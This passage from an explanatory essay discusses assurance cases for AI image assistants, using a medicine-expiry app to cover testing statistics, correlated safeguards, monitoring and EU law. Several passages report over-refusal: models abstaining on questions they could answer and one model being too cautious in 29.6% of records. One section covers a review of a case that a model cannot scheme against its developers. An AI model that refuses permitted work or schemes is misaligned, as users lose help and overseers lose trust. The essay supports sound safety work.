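The team began with a standard hazard analysis of nine situations, including intersections, lane changes, overtaking and reversing. The analysis lists what could go wrong in each situation and rates how severe, likely and controllable it is. The team then wrote two reusable argument patterns, one for the claim that the system rejects dangerous instructions and one for the claim that it accepts adequate ones.

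Hazard analysis normally covers only harmful events, so Yu and colleagues extended it to list safe instructions and what should happen when the system follows them. An assistant's assurance case likewise needs to balance wrong answers against needless refusals.

Other parts of the approach don't transfer well to an open-ended assistant. Nine situations cover much of ordinary driving, but nobody can list everything a person might ask about a picture. The driving patterns also sort instructions into safe and dangerous ones, whereas a safe question about a packet, such as "Has this expired?", leads to harm when the assistant answers it wrongly. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous instructions, inconsistent perception and uncertainty for later work, and these cause many of an assistant's failures.

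The SimLingo case also applies only to a simulator, where the software tracks the position of every pedestrian and can record every collision. In a kitchen, no software holds the correct date for the packet, and a misread date may go unnoticed. An operator can make the problem manageable by writing a case for one use instead of for the whole assistant.

### A short case for the medicine packet

The case covers an adult at home who photographs the printed carton of a medicine sold in the EU and asks whether the medicine has expired. The claim is that the app calls at most 1 in 1,000 expired packets "in date" and gives a verdict on at least 90% of legible photographs. It excludes dates stamped into foil, advice on doses and medicines spoiled by heat.

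The argument has five steps:

1. Ordinary software confirms that a photograph has arrived and isn't black.
2. The assistant copies out the printed date in response to a fixed question, without seeing the user's own remarks.
3. A separate text-reading program reads the same photograph. If the two dates differ, the app asks for another photograph, and if they differ again it refers the user to a pharmacist.
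4. Ordinary code compares the agreed date with today's date.
5. The app shows the name of the medicine and an enlarged picture of the date, or reads both aloud.

The last step protects blind users less, because they can hear the date but can't compare it with the print. If the claim covers blind users, the first four steps have to meet the target without it.

The case depends on the phone's clock being right and the carton still holding its original contents. One defeater is a shop's sticker with a later date. Both readers would report the same false date, so step 3 wouldn't detect the error. The operator can either test cartons with stickers and add a safeguard, or exclude them from the claim.

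The table sets out how she could handle each failure. The limits in the last column are illustrative.

| Failure | Test before release | Run-time measure | Signal in use | Withdraw when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No photograph, or a black one | Requests with no file and with black images | Software checks the file first | Verdicts logged without a valid file | One such verdict occurs |
| Photograph of the wrong packet | Questions paired with other packets | App names the medicine | Share of users who reject the name | The share doubles from its trial level |
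| Verdict doesn't depend on the image | Matched photographs that differ only in the date | App asks for the printed date, not a verdict | Regular tests with matched photographs | A changed date leaves the reading unchanged |
| Explanation misreports the reading | Check that the enlarged area contains the date | App shows the print instead of the reasoning trace | Reviewed sample of enlarged areas | More than 2% miss the date |
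| False remark or sticker | Same cartons with true, false and no added words | Remarks stay out of the reading step; app shows the print | Log of text sent to the model; reviewed stickers | A remark reaches the model, or a sticker causes a false "in date" |
| Misread date | 3,000 expired cartons | Second text reader | Disagreements between readers; monthly review | Reviewers find four false "in date" verdicts in 1,000 expired packets |
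| Guess at an illegible date, or needless refusal | Sharp and blurred photographs of the same cartons | One retry, then a pharmacist | Share of requests that end without a verdict | The share exceeds 15% for two weeks |
| Supplier changes the model | Full retest of each version | App accepts only the tested version | Version number; fixed photographs rerun daily | The version is unknown or untested |

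The operator can sometimes withdraw part of the app and leave the rest running. If the enlarged pictures often miss the date, the operator can remove them, provided the rest of the argument still holds without them. If the verdicts are wrong, the app could still magnify the print for users who can see it. The plan should also include an alternative for blind users.

### How much 3,000 clean results prove

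Suppose the complete app checks 3,000 expired cartons and never calls one "in date". If the true failure rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx \frac{3}{3000} = \frac{1}{1000}$$

The test therefore supports a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. An app with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass by luck about one time in 20. One failure would raise the upper limit to about 1 in 630, so the operator could no longer make her claim from this test alone.

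The calculation requires the 3,000 cases to represent the stated use. If the team photographed 30 carton designs 100 times each, and failures depend mainly on the design, the test is closer to 30 cases than to 3,000. Finding no failures in 30 cases supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 10%. An average can also hide a group with a higher failure rate. If 300 of the cartons had pale print on silver card, finding no failures among them would support only a rate below about 1% for that group.

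Fixing a failure and rerunning the same 3,000 photographs doesn't restore the original limit either, because the team has now adjusted the app to those photographs. The team needs to test it on new ones.

A model is unlikely to meet this target by itself. Garg and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 misidentified about 2% of products in clear photographs, a rate that would produce about 60 failures in 3,000 cases. Recognising a product is a different task from reading a date, but the gap between that figure and the target shows how much the second reader and the retry rule would have to reduce failures, and why the test has to cover the whole app.

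### Testing the safeguards

Each run-time measure is one piece of evidence in the assurance case, and showing that it works requires a controlled experiment. Suppose the assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are wrong. The second text reader's output conflicts with 50 of the 1,000, including 12 of the wrong ones. Withholding those 50 answers leaves 8 errors.

The reader does much better than chance, since withholding 50 answers at random would remove one error on average. But if withholding the 50 answers with the lowest token probabilities would remove 10 errors, the reader's advantage over that method, which needs no second system, is only two errors. Critics ran this kind of control on contrastive decoding, which had looked effective, and found that random numbers often did as well.

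The experiment also has to count the good answers a safeguard prevents. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, gave three open models the same pictures and questions with and without an instruction to abstain if the answer was uncertain, unsupported or not explicitly visible. With the instruction, all three models abstained more often on all three question sets, including on questions they otherwise answered. The scores behind the refusals still changed when the researchers corrupted the pictures, so the models hadn't simply stopped using them.

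However, these results don't show how many correct answers the instruction removed. Gupta and Chakraborty defined abstention by what a model wrote, whether or not its original answer was right, so some of the removed answers may have been errors. They also give "not visible" as an example of an abstention, but in POPE, one of the question sets, that is a reasonable way to answer "no" about an absent object.

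The type of safeguard also affects what evidence she needs. Lee and colleagues distinguish limits built into a model, such as trained refusals, from limits imposed by the software around it. For a software filter, she can inspect the software and confirm that every request passes through the filter. A trained refusal has no such checkpoint, so she has to try to break it, and again whenever the supplier updates the model.

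### Two checks that may count as one

Lee and colleagues describe a "barrier argument", in which one safeguard catches what another misses. It works only if the safeguards are independent. Suppose each of two checks misses 10% of wrong dates. If $m$ is that miss rate and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\, m(1 - m)$$

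If the two checks fail independently, $\rho$ is 0 and the share of wrong dates that get past both is 1%. If both checks rely on the same vision encoder and fail on exactly the same photographs, $\rho$ is 1 and the share is 10%, so the second check adds nothing. With a correlation of 0.3, the share is 3.7%.

Buying the checks from two companies doesn't guarantee independence, because both products could contain the same encoder. Blur can also make two different encoders fail at once. The operator should measure the overlap by giving both checks the same set of dates known to be wrong and counting how many get past both. If 60 out of 1,000 do, the operator should use 6% in the assurance case, whatever the suppliers say about their designs.

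### Right decisions on the wrong evidence

A safeguard can also produce the right result for the wrong reason. An assistant might refuse a dangerous request because it detected the danger in the picture, or because the question contained an alarming word. An assistant that relies on the word could fail when the danger appears only in the picture.

*EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026) is a test built from 1,181 pairs of an image and a request, in areas such as health, fraud and privacy. For each pair, the expected response is to answer, answer with caution, warn or refuse. The reference notes record which words and visual details justify that response.

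Eleven models were each tested in three ways. Each model first responded as it would to an ordinary user. In a separate request, it reported the risk and the evidence for it. Finally, it responded to 2,452 altered versions of the scenarios. One alteration might change the label on a bottle from bleach to water, so that a question about drinking it no longer needs a warning. Others changed only irrelevant details, so the response should have stayed the same.

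GPT-5.4 judged the results, and across 12,459 records the models chose the right level of caution 39.6% of the time. They chose correctly and reported adequate evidence in 9.8% of all records. In the other 29.8%, about three-quarters of the correct choices, they didn't report adequate evidence.

The table shows five of the models. The fourth column gives the share of cases in which a model treated the original as unsafe and then became less cautious when the danger was gone. The last column gives the share of scenarios in which the response and all the reported evidence were correct.

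| Model | Right level of caution (%) | Unsafe requests answered (%) | Recognised danger, then relaxed (%) | Response and all evidence right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.8 | 32.0 | 58.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 51.9 | 38.7 | 55.2 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.0 | 54.0 | 41.0 | 9.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.5 | 20.7 | 58.4 | 15.2 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision | 31.0 | 61.1 | 35.6 | 4.8 |

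Qwen3-VL-4B chose the right level of caution most often but almost never got the full evidence right. Claude Opus 4.6 answered the fewest unsafe requests, though the judge found it too cautious in 29.6% of its records. It recognised 77.9% of the dangers that the alterations later removed, and became less cautious in 74.9% of the cases it had recognised. Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision became less cautious in 96.4% of the cases it had recognised, but recognised only 37.0% of the dangers.

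The models scored an average of about 71 out of 100 for identifying the relevant text and visual details, but 44 for explaining how the two together created a risk.

The evidence reports are weaker proof than the altered scenarios. A model wrote its report in a separate request, so the report doesn't show what the model relied on when it answered the user. A model could also use the right evidence and describe it badly. GPT-5.4 both wrote the reference notes and judged the answers, and it didn't see the images when judging. In a check of 200 records, it agreed with human annotators on 92.5% of decisions and 84.3% of evidence fields. Li and Liu make no claim about the models' internal reasoning, and they say the test doesn't certify a model for deployment.

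The operator of the packet app can borrow the design by pairing the changed-date test with one that changes the carton's colour, which should not affect the verdict. If the app passes both tests on many cartons, she has better reason to expect it to handle packets outside her test set.

### Monitoring and the decision to withdraw

Of the 112 studies of safety cases that Lee and colleagues reviewed, at most 10% linked their claims to monitoring in use.

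The packet app needs two kinds of monitoring. Rerunning a fixed set of photographs every day can reveal a change in the model, but it can't show that users have begun to photograph foil strips instead of cartons. To detect that, reviewers have to look at recent photographs from users who have agreed to share them.

A withdrawal limit also has error rates. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 expired packets a month and the operator withdraws the verdicts after four false "in date" results in a month. If the true error rate is 1 in 1,000, as claimed, there will be four or more false results in about 2% of months, or about a 20% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If the error rate rises to 5 in 1,000, the chance of reaching the limit in a given month is about 73%.

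She could set the limit at three to detect problems sooner, but she would get more false alarms. The review is also a lot of work. If one packet in ten has expired, the reviewers must check 10,000 photographs to find 1,000 expired packets. A small operator who can't do that much review should claim a higher failure rate or restrict the app to uses where an error matters less.

Choosing the limit before release matters more than the exact number, because after an incident an operator under commercial pressure can usually find a reason to wait for more data.

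### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists exam scoring, CV sorting and safety components in robot-assisted surgery among the high-risk uses. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems cover much of what an assurance case would contain, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

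Those duties don't apply yet, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, education and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, including medical devices. These dates are fixed, whether or not the technical standards are ready.

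An assistant sold to diagnose disease from X-rays would normally count as a medical device, so it has to meet EU device law in the meantime. Before many such products go on sale, an outside organisation called a notified body checks them against EU law. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* explains that the August 2028 date applies to AI devices that need this check. To avoid duplication, the amendment limits some of the AI Act's requirements where device law protects people equally well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements.

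The packet app probably falls outside the high-risk category, since it only reads a printed date. The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also narrows the term "safety component" to systems whose provider intends them to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. It excludes systems that solely assist users.

Whether a system is classified as high-risk depends heavily on the purpose its provider states, even if people use it in other ways that could cause harm. Users already ask general image apps how much medicine to take. An assurance case can cover foreseeable uses like this even where the high-risk rules don't apply.

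The timing leaves another gap, because high-risk systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the new duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Since 2 August 2026, a duty that applies more widely has required providers to inform users that they are interacting with an AI system.

### System cards and outside reviews

Developers of large models often publish system cards, which describe a model and report tests of it. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, for example, includes the experiment with deleted chart images. An operator can use a system card as evidence about the model, but it isn't a case for her app. She still has to show that a result on charts applies to medicine cartons and that her app runs the version the developer tested.

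Outside reviewers can find weaknesses that the builders of a safety case have missed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports on an outside review of Google DeepMind's case that a model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developers' wishes. The reviewers held the case to the standard they consider suitable for deployment decisions.

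They found that the main claim was too vague and that the case didn't adequately describe the system or the setting in which people would use it. The claim was that the model lacked dangerous abilities, but the evaluations recorded only its behaviour in particular tasks. The packet case has less of this problem because its claim is about behaviour that testers can observe. It would have the same problem if the operator claimed that the assistant "understands" expiry dates.

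The reviewers also built counter-cases, which argue against the safety claim, and recommend them as a remedy for confirmation bias. An outsider could try to show that the packet app is unsafe by testing it with old cartons, stickers and the light of a dim bathroom.

### The objection that the case becomes paperwork

Critics worry that a team will decide to release a product and only then write the safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that developers who write cases for their own systems are prone to motivated reasoning. They may choose test tasks that are less likely to reveal a dangerous ability. The packet team could do this without noticing by photographing clean cartons on an office desk.

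Feakins and colleagues discuss a related criticism from Greenblatt, who says that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Safety engineers call this problem "paper safety", meaning a safety case that merely rubber-stamps a decision.

Feakins and colleagues reply that this describes cases done badly. A proper case begins with the first design decisions and continues until the system goes out of service. Its purpose is to guide the collection of evidence about risks. They compare it with aviation, where engineers make aircraft safe by reducing risks throughout development, and test flights are only part of the argument. They fault much of the work on AI safety cases for arguing mainly that developers tested a finished model and found nothing wrong.

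The reply is persuasive about what a good case should be, but it doesn't show that companies will write good ones or that the cases will prevent harm. Lee and colleagues' review gives the critics some support. Besides the lack of monitoring, many studies didn't define an acceptable level of risk or how good the evidence had to be.

Writing a case also takes time that a small team could spend on testing. For the packet app, the claim, the five steps and the table fit on two or three pages, and most of the effort should go into the photographs. To judge whether those pages have any effect, an outside reviewer can ask which test results led the team to change the app or narrow the claim, and whether anyone has the authority to withdraw it when a limit is reached.
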